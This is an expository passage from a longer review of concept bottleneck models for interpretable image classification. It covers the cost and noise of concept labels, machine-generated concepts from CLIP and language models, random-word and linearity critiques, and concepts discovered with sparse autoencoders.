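If "bone spur" needs explaining, a designer can also train the network on labels for simpler concepts. Suppose radiologists also label whether the bone's outline "protrudes" and whether the protrusion is "as bright as bone". The encoder first predicts these two values, p and b, and then computes the probability of a spur from the logit 4p + 3b − 4.9. With p and b both at 0.9, the logit is 1.4 and the probability is 0.80. A doctor who asks why the model reported a spur can now see how p and b produced that result, and can check and correct them.

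A designer can add a layer of labelled features so that a "bone spur" score of 0.8 is explained by a "protrudes" score of 0.9, but the "protrudes" score is then just as unexplained. Adding another layer for edges and curves leaves those scores unexplained in turn. However many labelled layers there are, the part of the network below the lowest one still turns pixels into the first named values, and training on labels doesn't show how it does so.

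More layers also require more labels. Adding two labels for spurs at each of four places in the joint would take about 291,000 new labels across all 36,369 knee observations. Like the first layer, each new one can leak and depend on the wrong cues. Eventually, people can't put the features into words. For example, a radiologist who can point to a spur may not be able to say what makes its edge look like one.

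The process can end with a formula, but not with a label. For example, the width of a joint space is the distance between two bone edges, and once someone has marked the edges, measuring it requires no learned network. Most of the star properties that Yin used are similar, since astronomers can calculate them from the raw measurements. Every step in these calculations has a short description. Image concepts such as "rufous belly" usually have no such formula, so designers train a network to recognise them.

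Few designs have even two levels of concepts. Sinha and Zhang describe one that links coarse concepts to finer ones and another, PEEB, that combines a hierarchy with a model that locates visible concepts in the image. De Santis and colleagues suggest adding more bottleneck layers, but their aim is to reduce leakage, and they have not tested the idea.

### What a user can do without a full explanation

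Knab and colleagues use the term "selective interpretability" for transparency only at the level of concepts. They say that full interpretability is often impractical for inputs such as images. The argument for accepting selective interpretability is that many users don't need full interpretability.

In one example, a model labels a photograph of a living room as a bedroom and reports "bed: 0.8". A user can see that there is no bed, set the value to zero, and get the right answer. To check the value, the user only has to recognise a bed, not know how the encoder detects one. Similarly, doctors often accept a radiologist's report of a bone spur without an explanation of how the radiologist's visual system works.

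Selective interpretability also lets a designer distinguish errors in the encoder from errors in the predictor, whereas in a standard network every fault shows up only as a wrong answer.

This is a good defence of using concept bottlenecks to check individual decisions, as long as the user can judge the concepts and has time to do so. But a doctor who checks all ten signs on every X-ray no longer needs the encoder, because the predictor could take the doctor's own readings. The encoder saves work only when people trust some of its values without checking them. If three of 112 bird attributes have wrong values, a user who checks ten at random will find at least one of the errors only about a quarter of the time. Starting with the values that most affect the answer would help, but the user would still have to trust the encoder for the rest.

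Checking a value also can't reveal that the encoder got it right for the wrong reason. If the encoder reports a grey forehead based on the bird's belly, a user who looks at the forehead will agree with it. The fault shows up only when a bird has an unusual combination of colours. To stop the model from reporting beds in living rooms, someone also has to know whether the 0.8 for "bed" came from the sofa, the cushions or the colour of the walls.

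The comparison with a radiologist is weaker than it looks, because a radiologist who can't describe every step of seeing a spur can still point to it on the X-ray and say what would change the judgement. An encoder that located concepts reliably could at least point to the spur, which would make it much easier to spot a concept value that came from the wrong part of the image.

### When matching results are enough

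Barbiero and colleagues give a formal reason to stop at the concepts. If the concepts C are complete, so that the rest of the input X adds no information about the answer Y, they call the answer conditionally interpretable given those concepts. The model then splits into two factors,

P(Y, C | X) = P(Y | C) P(C | X)

and only P(Y | C) has to be explained to account for the answer. In a plain bottleneck, this condition holds exactly for the model's own outputs, since the predictor receives nothing except the predicted concept values.

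The split greatly reduces the checking needed for the predictor, but not for the encoder. The predictor gives the same answer for two photographs with identical concept values, so checking it on one covers both. The encoder may assign the value 1 for "yellow beak" to both a yellow-beaked bird and a white-beaked bird on a lake, and confirming that the first value is correct doesn't show whether the second is.

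Barbiero and colleagues set two requirements for the encoder. Changes that are irrelevant to a concept should not affect its value, so rotating a picture of a red digit should leave "red" unchanged. Relevant changes should update the concepts correctly, so turning a red background blue should switch "red" off and "blue" on. Both requirements apply to the encoder's outputs and do not specify how it computes them.

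That follows from their definition of interpretability, which requires only that the model and the user reach matching results. An encoder that agreed with a birder about every possible photograph would be fully interpretable to that birder, even if nobody could say how it worked. This is a weaker requirement than explaining how the input produces the value, but it is reasonable for many purposes, since such an encoder would never mislead the birder.

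The tested bird encoders don't meet the weaker demand either. Covering an unrelated part of the bird changed their concept values, which violates the first requirement. They often gave Bader and colleagues' yellow-crowned blue jays the same crown value as an ordinary blue jay, which violates the second. Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree, so these encoders still count as partly interpretable, on the photographs where their concept values match a birder's judgment.

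## Why the labels are often missing

An encoder can learn to match a birder's judgment only if someone has recorded that judgment for thousands of photographs, and most datasets have no such records. "Missing labels" can mean several different problems, and solving one often leaves the others in place. To train on concepts, a designer needs:

- a list of concepts that are relevant to the task
- a definition of each concept that the annotators share
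- a label for each concept on each training example
- completeness, so that the concepts together hold all the information needed to predict the answer

Useful concept labels can be unavailable for several reasons. There may be no list of concepts to label. Someone who wants to predict which healthy-looking knees will hurt in five years may have willing radiologists and a large budget, but no list of signs to give them. Labellers may also disagree about what a concept means. The crowdworkers who labelled the bird photographs covered every attribute on their list, but disagreed about where "red" ends and "rufous" begins. Even a well-defined concept may not have been recorded for every case. Radiologists agree fairly well on what a bone spur is, but nobody recorded spurs for patients whose knees never reached grade 2. Finally, a well-defined, fully labelled list may be incomplete. Two species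 of sparrow may share every attribute on it because it omits the streak that separates them.

### The price of a million judgments

Labeling 10,000 images for 100 concepts requires a million judgments. At three seconds each, they take 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Having three people make every judgment takes 2,500 hours. These figures are illustrative, but real estimates are of a similar kind.

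*COCO Attributes*, a project to label everyday photographs, priced the labelling of 200 attributes on about 180,000 objects at $60,480. That would cover 36 million judgments, with online workers paid 7 cents for every 50 images, plus Amazon's fee. A worker who took three seconds per image would earn only $1.68 an hour, and at $12 an hour the same work would cost $360,000. The project's cheaper option was to label each attribute only on the tenth of objects most likely to have it, for $6,048. This leaves the other nine-tenths unlabelled, and someone first has to guess which objects are likely to have the attribute.

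Three seconds is a reasonable guess for ordinary objects. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 online workers to mark which concepts were present in photographs of scenes and then guess how a model had classified each photograph.

| Concepts to judge | Median time per image | Time per concept | Share of present concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
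| 8 | 17.4 s | 2.2 s | 71.7% |
| 16 | 27.5 s | 1.7 s | 61.0% |
| 32 | 46.2 s | 1.4 s | 56.8% |

The workers took less than three seconds per concept, but with a list of 32 concepts they missed more than 40% of those present. A longer list therefore costs more and may also produce worse labels.

Published times and costs for medical concept labels are hard to find, but the size of the datasets gives a rough idea of the work involved. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou and Yuksekgonul, 2023) describes 3,230 images of skin disease that dermatologists labelled with 48 clinical concepts. That is about 155,000 judgments, or 129 hours at three seconds each. Reading all 18 signs on all 36,369 knee observations would take about 546 hours at the same speed. Both workloads are manageable, but a specialist's hour costs far more than a crowdworker's, and three seconds may be too short for a subtle sign on an X-ray.

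### Labels for the species, not the bird

Wah, Branson and colleagues took the attributes in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* from an online tool for identifying birds. The tool's vocabulary gave them 28 questions with 312 possible answers, including 15 belly colours. Labelling all the photographs this way takes about 330,000 questions, compared with 3.7 million yes-or-no judgments. Wah and colleagues warned that attribute labels are more subjective and prone to error than species labels.

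The files of *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* record how certain each worker was of an answer and how many seconds it took. They also give the percentage of the time that people judged each attribute to be present for each species. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote, which discards this detail, so an attribute that workers saw on 51 percent of a species' photographs gets the same label as one they saw on 99 percent.

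The vote removes careless mistakes very well. If all 60 photographs of a species show black wings and each worker is independently right 80 percent of the time, the chance that the vote is wrong is less than one in a million. But the vote also removes real differences between birds. If 36 of the photographs show males with a red crown and 24 show females without one, all 60 get the label "red crown", which is false for the 24 females. More careful workers would not help, because the vote would still override their correct answers about the females.

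Koh and colleagues treated hidden body parts inconsistently. The dataset records which parts are visible in each photograph, but they used this record only when simulating corrections, not in training. A crow with its wings out of view therefore counted as having black wings during training, while a correction set "black wings" to 0.

Labelling whole classes is attractive because it can take much less time than labelling individual images. The old table of 50 animals and 85 attributes has 4,250 entries, which would take about three and a half hours to fill in at three seconds each. At the same rate, labelling each of the dataset's 30,475 images separately would take more than 2,000 hours.

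### What wrong labels do to a model

In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured the damage from bad labels by randomly flipping concept labels in the bird data before training. They also changed species labels at the same rate. Wrong concept labels alone did almost as much harm as both kinds of error together.

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy, independent | Species accuracy, independent | Concept accuracy, joint | Species accuracy, joint |
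|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 92.4% | – |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 85.9% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 67.6% | 59.8% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 57.3% | 50.1% |

Most attributes are rare, so always answering "absent" would give a concept accuracy of about 90 percent. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, the independent model's encoder is already slightly below that, even though the model's concept accuracy seems to hold up much better than its species accuracy.

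Random flips do the most damage to the labels of rare concepts. If an attribute is present on 10 percent of birds and 40 percent of labels are wrong, 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 42 percent of photographs are labelled "present", and only one in seven of those labels is true. Park and colleagues found that about 23 percent of concepts lost more accuracy than the average. At 40 percent noise, the model was right about these concepts only 39.6 percent of the time, against 98.6 percent for the rest. They are probably mostly attributes that a species does have, since an encoder biased towards "absent" gets those wrong. These concepts also matter most for predicting the species. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights were all in this group.

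The joint model is more worrying in one way, because at the highest noise level it still identified half of the species, although its concept values were right only 57 percent of the time. Those values clearly still carried information about the species, even though they had little to do with the concepts they were named after.

Correcting the concepts can't fully repair this damage, because the independent model's predictor also trained on the flipped labels. When Park and colleagues corrected every concept, a model trained on clean labels identified 99.8 percent of species, but one trained with 40 percent label noise identified only 53.1 percent.

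Few real datasets are likely to have 40 percent of their labels wrong, and real mistakes aren't random. People confuse similar attributes, such as red and rufous. Park and colleagues also tried confining the errors to groups such as wing colour, and the results were about as bad. Errors did less harm on the animal dataset than on the bird dataset, perhaps because animals such as zebras and whales differ in many attributes, so a few wrong ones matter less. Accuracy on the 50 animal classes fell only from 86.5 to 82.3 percent at 20 percent noise, though it dropped to 41.9 percent at 40 percent.

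Changes to training help a little. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for network weights where the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly, raised species accuracy from 50.4 to 54.2 percent at 20 percent noise. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a different concept loss also made models less sensitive to flipped labels. Correcting the standard model's ten least certain concept predictions during use had a much larger effect, raising its accuracy to 82.0 percent at the same noise level. But someone then has to supply ten correct labels for every new photograph, so much of the work saved on training labels has to be done later.

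### Borrowed labels

A designer without concept labels can borrow them from another dataset, as the post-hoc bottleneck models do. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the choice of dataset matters for methods that explain an already trained network. They explained the same scene classifier twice, once with concept labels from the ADE20k photograph collection and once with labels from the Pascal collection.

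The explanations differed a great deal. With ADE20k, the most important concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink, while with Pascal they were plaything and road. The researchers named 123 of the network's units with each collection, and 60 of them got very different names. One was "pool table" according to ADE20k and "horse" according to Pascal. The network was the same, so the differences came from the labelled pictures. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12 percent of the Pascal images but only 0.5 percent of the ADE20k ones.

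They also fitted a direction in the network's internal space to each of 32 concepts. The two collections' directions for the same concept were nearly at right angles on average, even for concepts that both directions detected well. This is weaker evidence than the changed names, because two very different directions can still rank pictures in a similar order when the network's features vary together.

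Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend borrowing concept labels from a dataset that resembles the one the network trained on. They admit that this is difficult because so few large datasets have concept labels that researchers mostly use the same two.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the answer

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concepts are often harder for a network to recognise than the classes they are meant to help identify. They scored detectors by normalised average precision, which measures how reliably a detector ranks the right images first, as if every concept and class were equally rare. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3 percent, while the concepts "toilet" and "shower" scored 39.9 and 18.8 percent. For birds, the median score was 2.3 percent for attributes and 65.9 percent for species.

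Some researchers conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes. If a network recognises bathrooms better than it recognises any object found in them, it probably isn't identifying bathrooms by first detecting objects such as toilets. But several weak clues can combine into a strong one, so a concept that is hard to detect may still contribute to the answer.

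The bird figure also makes attributes seem harder to detect than they are. Suppose a detector finds 80 percent of the birds with an attribute and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. If one bird in ten has the attribute, 47 percent of its flags are right. If the calculation assumes that only one bird in 200 has it, as with a species, 4 percent are. The concept detectors were also simple linear models on top of a general image network, whereas the class scores came from networks trained for those classes. The networks that Koh and colleagues trained on the voted attributes predicted them well. So networks can learn these attributes from concept labels, but a designer who skips the labels can't count on finding the attributes in an existing network.

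### Complete lists and readable lists

Even a careful list of labelled features usually leaves out something relevant. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) uses labelled features to work out which ones cause a trained network's predictions. To account for these omissions, it uses a type of causal diagram that allows for unmeasured common causes. For example, a radiologist may mark fluid around the lungs on a chest X-ray, but the network may also respond to image quality, which is not labelled.

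The bird attributes are less of an exception than they seem. The clean model identified 99.8 percent of species when given all the "true" values, but largely because the majority vote makes these values almost a code for the species. Labels based only on what is visible in a single photograph, where a branch might hide half the bird, would give much less information about the species.

Adding concepts makes a list more complete but harder to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that 82 percent of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 percent chose 64. They recommend staying below 32. The bird list is more than three times that long, and when Espinosa Zarlenga cut it to 22 attributes, an independent bottleneck identified fewer than half of the species. In principle, 32 yes-or-no concepts are enough because they allow more than four billion combinations, but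 it is hard to find 32 that are visible in most photographs and separate similar birds.

The limit of 32 concepts may not apply to every user. The participants were online workers who had to judge every concept on the list, whereas a birder could look at just the few that mattered most for a particular prediction. Shorter lists weren't much more useful than longer ones. Participants correctly guessed which of four classes the model had chosen 64.8 percent of the time with 8 concepts, 63.6 percent with 32, and 60.0 percent with ten example pictures and no concepts.

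### When nobody knows the concepts

More money can buy more labels only if someone can list the concepts to label. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, object that concept bottleneck models and concept whitening require the concepts to be chosen before training, which assumes that people already know what matters for the task.

A designer who wants to predict future pain from X-rays of healthy-looking knees might fall back on labels for the ten signs that radiologists use for arthritis. Nearly all of these knees would have zeros for all ten signs, so a predictor that receives only those labels would have to give them the same answer. If the X-rays do contain an early warning that radiologists have never noticed, the predictor couldn't use it, even if the ten labels were accurate.

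Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest training the network on the task first and looking for concepts afterwards. A user collects some examples with a concept and some without, and a classifier finds the region of the network's internal space that contains the examples with the concept. This region can have several separate parts. Tigers and zebras both have stripes, but a network trained to tell animals apart may place them far apart. The share of a class's examples that fall inside the region indicates how closely the class is tied to the concept.

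Looking for concepts after training needs far fewer labels, because a user can illustrate each concept with a modest set of examples and try new concepts without retraining. But someone still has to think of the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar report that networks learned the grading system for prostate cancer without being taught it, but they could recognise it only because doctors already had that system. Finding a region for a concept also shows only that the network separates examples with the concept from those without it. It doesn't show that the network uses the concept to reach its answer. For a task that nobody understands, it is still better to look for concepts after training, because the network is free to learn something new.

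### Where experts already have the words

The shortage of labels is a much weaker objection in fields where experts already describe what they see in standard terms. Radiologists were describing the signs of arthritis and birders were using field guides long before anyone trained a network on them. Most of the quantities in Yin's star model can be obtained without annotators.

Earlier medical datasets with detailed labels mostly covered a single disease, such as osteoarthritis or melanoma. For SkinCon, a dermatology dataset, two dermatologists chose 48 concepts from the terms their profession uses to describe skin lesions, so the same labels are useful for many diseases. Daneshjou and Yuksekgonul used the labels to find out why an existing model made mistakes and to build post-hoc bottleneck models. The dataset also includes labels for 656 images from a second collection with a wide range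 of skin tones, so researchers can check whether concepts learned on one set of patients carry over to another.

Even SkinCon has few examples of many signs. Only 22 of its 48 concepts appear in at least 50 of the 3,230 images in its main set. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of the 18 knee signs, including cysts and worn-down bone, because they were too rare. To collect 50 examples of a sign that appears in one image in 200, dermatologists would have to examine about 10,000 images, roughly three times as many as SkinCon's main set contains.

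## Replacing human labels with machine labels or discovered concepts

A designer who can't pay dermatologists to examine 10,000 images for one rare sign can try to do without most of their labels. The designer can combine a small number of human labels with unlabelled data, use rules in place of labels, get labels from other models, or look for features that a trained network already has and name those. Each method relies on an assumption that careful human labelling would have made unnecessary.

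### Spreading a few human labels

In semi-supervised training, people label a small part of the data, and an encoder trained on that part predicts labels for the rest. A second round of training then uses the confident predictions as if they were human labels. This saves a lot of labeling work when images that the network represents similarly also share the concept.

Spreading labels this way can also make a shortcut worse. In the earlier set of 1,000 bird photographs, beak colour and water in the background disagreed in only 20. Suppose people label just 100 of the photographs, including two of the exceptions, and the encoder learns to respond to water. It labels the other 900 by their backgrounds and gets 18 of them wrong. Water now matches 998 of the 1,000 labels, while the true beak colour matches only 982. If people had labelled every photograph, water would have matched 980 labels and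 beak colour all 1,000, so spreading the labels has made water a better predictor of them than beak colour.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues build post-hoc models from a few labels, without retraining the network. For each concept, they take 50 pairs of pictures, one with the concept and one without, and fit a linear classifier to the network's features h. If v is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, the concept's value for a new picture is (h · v)/‖v‖². An ordinary concept bottleneck needed about 20 times as many annotations to reach a similar accuracy on pictures of birds.

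Yuksekgonul and colleagues used eight concepts from another dataset to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. Their model reached an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. On a second collection of lesions the gap was wider, 0.736 compared with 0.821, though they describe the two models as matching.

The method assumes that the labelled examples differ only in whether the concept is present. If most of the pictures of a "blue-whitish veil" came from one clinic's camera, the direction would reflect the camera as well as the veil. Someone still has to list the concepts and find examples of each.

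### Labels from rules

If a rule links concepts to the answer, the answer's label can be used to supervise the concepts. Suppose a knee counts as severe exactly when it has a bone spur or a narrow joint space (real grading is more complicated). For a severe knee, the encoder gives a probability of 0.6 for the spur and 0.3 for the narrowing. If the two are independent, at least one is present with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72, so the loss is −ln 0.72 = 0.33.

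Raising either value lowers the loss, but the probability of "severe" rises by 0.7 per unit of the spur value and only 0.4 per unit of the narrowing value. The spur value has the larger effect because it was already higher, so training raises it more, even if the X-ray shows only a narrow joint space.

Bortolotti and colleagues' system identified the digits poorly even with the correct odd-or-even rule built in, because many sets of concept values can satisfy the same rule. Rules ease the shortage of labels if they are true of every example and only the intended concept values satisfy them, but the second condition is much harder to check than the first.

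A knowledge graph can supply rules about whole classes. ConceptNet, a public one, links "cat" to "whiskers". Labelling every photograph of a cat "whiskers" on that basis would repeat a flaw of the bird labels, since a cat photographed from behind would get the label too. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use ConceptNet more cautiously, only to choose the concepts. They collect everything it links to each class as a part, a property, a material, a broader category or a larger whole, which gave 206 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 527 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. A vision-language model then scores the pictures.

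### Lists from a language model, scores from CLIP

CLIP, the vision-language model that most of these designs use, turns a picture and a phrase into two lists of numbers of the same length. The score for picture xᵢ and phrase tⱼ is

Pᵢⱼ = E_I(xᵢ) · E_T(tⱼ)

where E_I and E_T are CLIP's image and text encoders. This gives a concept value for any phrase without a single concept label.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' model classified 83.3 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly with CLIP's scores, and 77.7 percent with directions learned from labelled examples. The concept lists also differed, so this doesn't show that the scores are better than labels. The researchers caution that CLIP is less reliable for specialist concepts such as the blue-whitish veil.

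Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automate the list as well:

1. They prompt GPT-3, a language model, for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it, and its broader categories. They then remove phrases that are too long, too close to a class name or to each other, or a poor fit to the training pictures.
2. They compute CLIP's score for every remaining phrase on every training picture.
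3. They train a linear layer on top of an existing network so that each unit's values rise and fall with CLIP's scores for its phrase. The measure of similarity cubes both sets of values, which gives the most weight to the highest-scoring pictures. Units that still match their phrase poorly on held-out pictures are dropped.
4. They fit a linear predictor with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

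The model identified bird species with 74.3 percent accuracy using 211 concepts, compared with 76.7 percent for the original network. On ImageNet, it reached 72.0 percent using 4,505 concepts, compared with 76.1 percent. Labelling ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures by hand for all 4,505 concepts would take nearly six billion judgments.

This removes most of the labeling work, but it assumes, not always correctly, that the language model lists relevant, visible concepts and that CLIP matches phrases to pictures as a person would. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found "Loud, rasping voice" and "A Mohs hardness of 10" in the filtered list for birds. A photograph can't show a voice, so a unit with that name has to respond to something else. GPT-3's list of things commonly seen around a class can also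 include backgrounds, though the concept names at least identify them. For birds, Oikarinen and colleagues used only the prompt about important features.

### Machine labels against expert labels

To find out what machine labels do to a model, Debole and colleagues gave every design the same human-made list of concepts, so that a poor list could not explain the results. They used three tasks:

- finding a red pill-shaped object in computer-drawn scenes, with 42 concepts for colours, shapes and sizes
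- predicting the recorded gender of celebrities from photographs, with 39 concepts such as "eyeglasses"
- identifying bird species, with the usual 112 attributes

They first compared the machine labels with the human ones. Grounding DINO is a detector that draws a box around whatever a phrase describes, and LLaVA answers questions about pictures. Each cell gives average precision (roughly how often a label is right), then average recall (roughly how much of what is present the labels capture).

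| Source of labels | Drawn scenes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The models produced the worst labels for the drawn scenes, even though these look easiest to a person. Debole and colleagues suspect that such pictures are too unlike the models' training images. CLIP's figures somewhat overstate its performance because the researchers used some of the true labels to set its cut-offs.

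The excellent bird figures may be misleading. LLaVA's prompt included a class name, and De Santis and colleagues note that the usual pipeline for Grounding DINO labels a concept only on pictures of the classes that concept belongs to. The human bird labels describe the species, so knowing the species makes them much easier to reproduce.

Debole and colleagues then trained bottleneck models on each kind of label. Their disentanglement score is 1 if each unit is informative about only one true concept and 0 if each unit is equally informative about all of them. Their leakage score is above zero when the predicted concepts contain more information about the answer than the true ones do.

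| Task and source of labels | Answer F1 | Concept score | Disentanglement | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, human | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Scenes, CLIP (label-free) | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Scenes, Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Faces, human | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Faces, CLIP (label-free) | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Faces, Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
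| Birds, human | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Birds, CLIP (label-free) | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Birds, Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

On faces, the label-free model gave better answers than the model trained on human labels, but its concepts were much worse, so a designer who checked only the answers would have chosen the label-free model.

The paper calls its concept score an AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5, but scores this low would mean that the units tend to rank pictures without the concept above pictures with it. The scores look more like a measure based on precision, for which guessing gives a low score when a concept is rare, so comparing them with each other is safer than comparing them with 0.5.

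The abstract states that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated, but the paper's figures support this only for leakage. Across 75 trained models, the concept score had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with a measure of unwanted links between concepts. Leakage instead had a correlation of 0.64 with answer accuracy. So accurate concepts tend to be better separated, but they can still leak, and answer accuracy is a poor guide to concept quality.

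The tiny leakage scores on birds are not reassuring either, because the true attributes nearly determine the species, so the predicted values can add little information about it.

These results apply to the fairly small models that designers typically use for labelling. Debole and colleagues expect that larger models might label better, at a higher cost. But even perfect machine labels would not change the other two claims, about robustness and about how the network extracts its features.

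### Bird classifiers built on random words

One way to test whether concept names matter is to replace them with random words. If they do, the model should become much less accurate.

De Santis and colleagues used random words as concepts for classifying birds with VLG-CBM, which trains on Grounding DINO's labels. The resulting model was about as accurate as an ordinary network, even though only one or two words accounted for 95 percent of each class's score.

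The labelling pipeline explains this. Suppose it assigns the word "teapot" to pelicans and then looks for teapots only in pictures of pelicans. Every picture labelled "teapot" will show a pelican, so the "teapot" unit learns to detect pelicans. When De Santis and colleagues had the detector label every concept on every picture, accuracy fell substantially with both random words and real concepts. Real concepts then did slightly better than random words, as long as each prediction relied on only a few concepts.

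Random words can also work without this flaw if there are enough of them. According to De Santis and colleagues, earlier studies found that about half as many concepts as network features can be enough. A predictor free to use all the concepts can then reconstruct most of the features from them.

If random words also give a high score, the original model's accuracy is no evidence that its "yellow beak" unit detects yellow beaks. The unit may still detect them.

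### When two linear layers act as one

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace some of these results to a structural flaw, which they call the linearity problem. In many designs that use vision-language models, a matrix W_c turns the network's features h into concept values, and a second matrix W_f turns those into scores for the classes. The scores are

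W_f (W_c h) = (W_f W_c) h = V h

so the two steps amount to a single linear classifier V applied to the features.

Suppose there are two features, and the best linear score for "waterbird" is 3h₁ + h₂, so V = (3  1). Let the concept "yellow beak" be h₁ + h₂ and "webbed feet" be h₁ − h₂. A predictor with weights 2 and 1 gives the best score:

(2  1) × [1 1; 1 −1] = (3  1)

The semicolon separates the rows of the matrix. Now replace the concepts with two random strings, "yeoxs" and "mdacdbud", whose values happen to be 2h₁ + h₂ and h₁ + h₂. With weights 2 and −1, the predictor gives exactly the same score:

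(2  −1) × [2 1; 1 1] = (3  1)

The strings work as well as the real concepts because each pair contains all the information in the two features. In general, if there are d features and W_c has rank d, which requires at least d concepts, a suitable W_f exists for every possible V, so the concept list does not limit the classifier. The list does limit the classifier when there are fewer concepts than features. For example, if "yellow beak" were the only concept, the predictor could produce only multiples of h₁ + h₂, so it could not produce 3h₁ + h₂.

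Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts for 2,048 backbone features, more than enough to bypass the concept list, but their bird model has only 211 concepts for 512 features. Both models also use sparse predictors, which generally can't reproduce an arbitrary V. Tapli and colleagues' statement that such a model behaves independently of its concept set is therefore too strong as a general rule.

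Their experiment shows that it can happen in practice, though. Linear models reached more than 85 percent accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet with random strings, and also with terms from Roman law.

If the first row of W_c really detects yellow beaks, its value is correct and a user who overwrites that value will still change the answer, even though the model is a single linear map. The problem is that the model would have been just as accurate if the row had detected something else.

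The proposed remedy is to put a non-linear step inside the encoder, so that the two matrices no longer combine. With this change, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on the 100 classes from 85.5 percent to about 60 percent, still far above the 1 percent that guessing would give. Random strings still work because the encoder learns to predict a vision-language model's scores for how well each string fits each picture, and even the scores for "yeoxs" depend on what is in the picture. Non-linearity makes the names matter more but doesn't stop leakage, and Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that their models need further tests for it.

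They also propose checking a concept list before training. For each picture, they take the 100 highest-scoring concepts, convert the scores to probabilities and compute the entropy, which is at most ln 100 = 4.61. A relevant list should give a low value, because only a few of its concepts fit any one picture. On the 100 ImageNet classes, GPT-3's concepts scored 3.66 and random strings 4.57. The gap was much smaller on birds, where the human attributes scored 4.31 and random strings 4.55. Some of that gap may come from list length, since the top 100 of a short list include many more weak matches than the top 100 of 2,500 strings.

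### Finding the features first

The designs above start with words and look for features to match them. A discovered-concept model starts with the features of a trained network and names them afterwards. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that turns the original features a into a new, usually longer list h and then reconstructs a from it:

h = ReLU(W_E (a − b) + b_E)

â = W_D h + b

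ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The second term penalises the sum of the entries of h, which keeps most of them at zero for any one picture. Researchers hope that each entry will respond to one recognisable thing.

To build their mechanistic concept bottleneck, published in March 2026, De Santis and colleagues show GPT-4.1 ten pictures that strongly activate an entry and ten that don't, and ask it to name the entry. They treat the name as only a guess about what the entry detects, so GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 pictures for each named concept, and they train a new concept layer on those labels. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used for ImageNet.

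The model reached 72.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet with about five concepts accounting for 95 percent of each class's score. The original network reached 76.2 percent. The label-free design reached 62.2 percent with the same number of concepts, which is good evidence that features found in the network predict the answer better than concepts listed in advance.

The evidence that the names are right is weaker. On birds, the concept units had an AUC of 0.90, but this measures agreement with GPT-4.1's labels, not with a birder's. For skin lesions, some names referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the highlighting that marked the relevant region. In the random-word test, real names clearly helped when a prediction relied on three to five concepts, but the advantage disappeared at ten or more.

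Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, published in October 2026, try to keep the list short. They train an ordinary classifier, the teacher, and add concepts from a sparse autoencoder one at a time until a simple predictor can imitate it. At each round, R holds the part of the teacher's scores that the chosen concepts can't yet explain. Each candidate concept, with values cⱼ across the pictures, gets the score

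sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖

and the highest score wins. For example, suppose R is (2, 2, 0, 0) on four pictures. A concept with values (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 4/√2 = 2.83, while one with values (1, 0, 1, 0) scores 1.41, so the method adds the first. To save time, it considers only concepts that are active in the parts of the pictures that the teacher uses and the current predictor misses.

On five of six image datasets, the method needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier using the whole autoencoder, and its accuracy mostly stayed close to the teacher's. The predictor also learns to work with only the first few concepts on the list, so it needs fewer for easy pictures. It recognised one gorilla with 90 percent confidence from two concepts, but needed 14 to reach 95 percent for a polar bear. The concepts are named last, when there are few enough to test each name by editing pictures.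 Stammer and colleagues still recommend that a person check the names.

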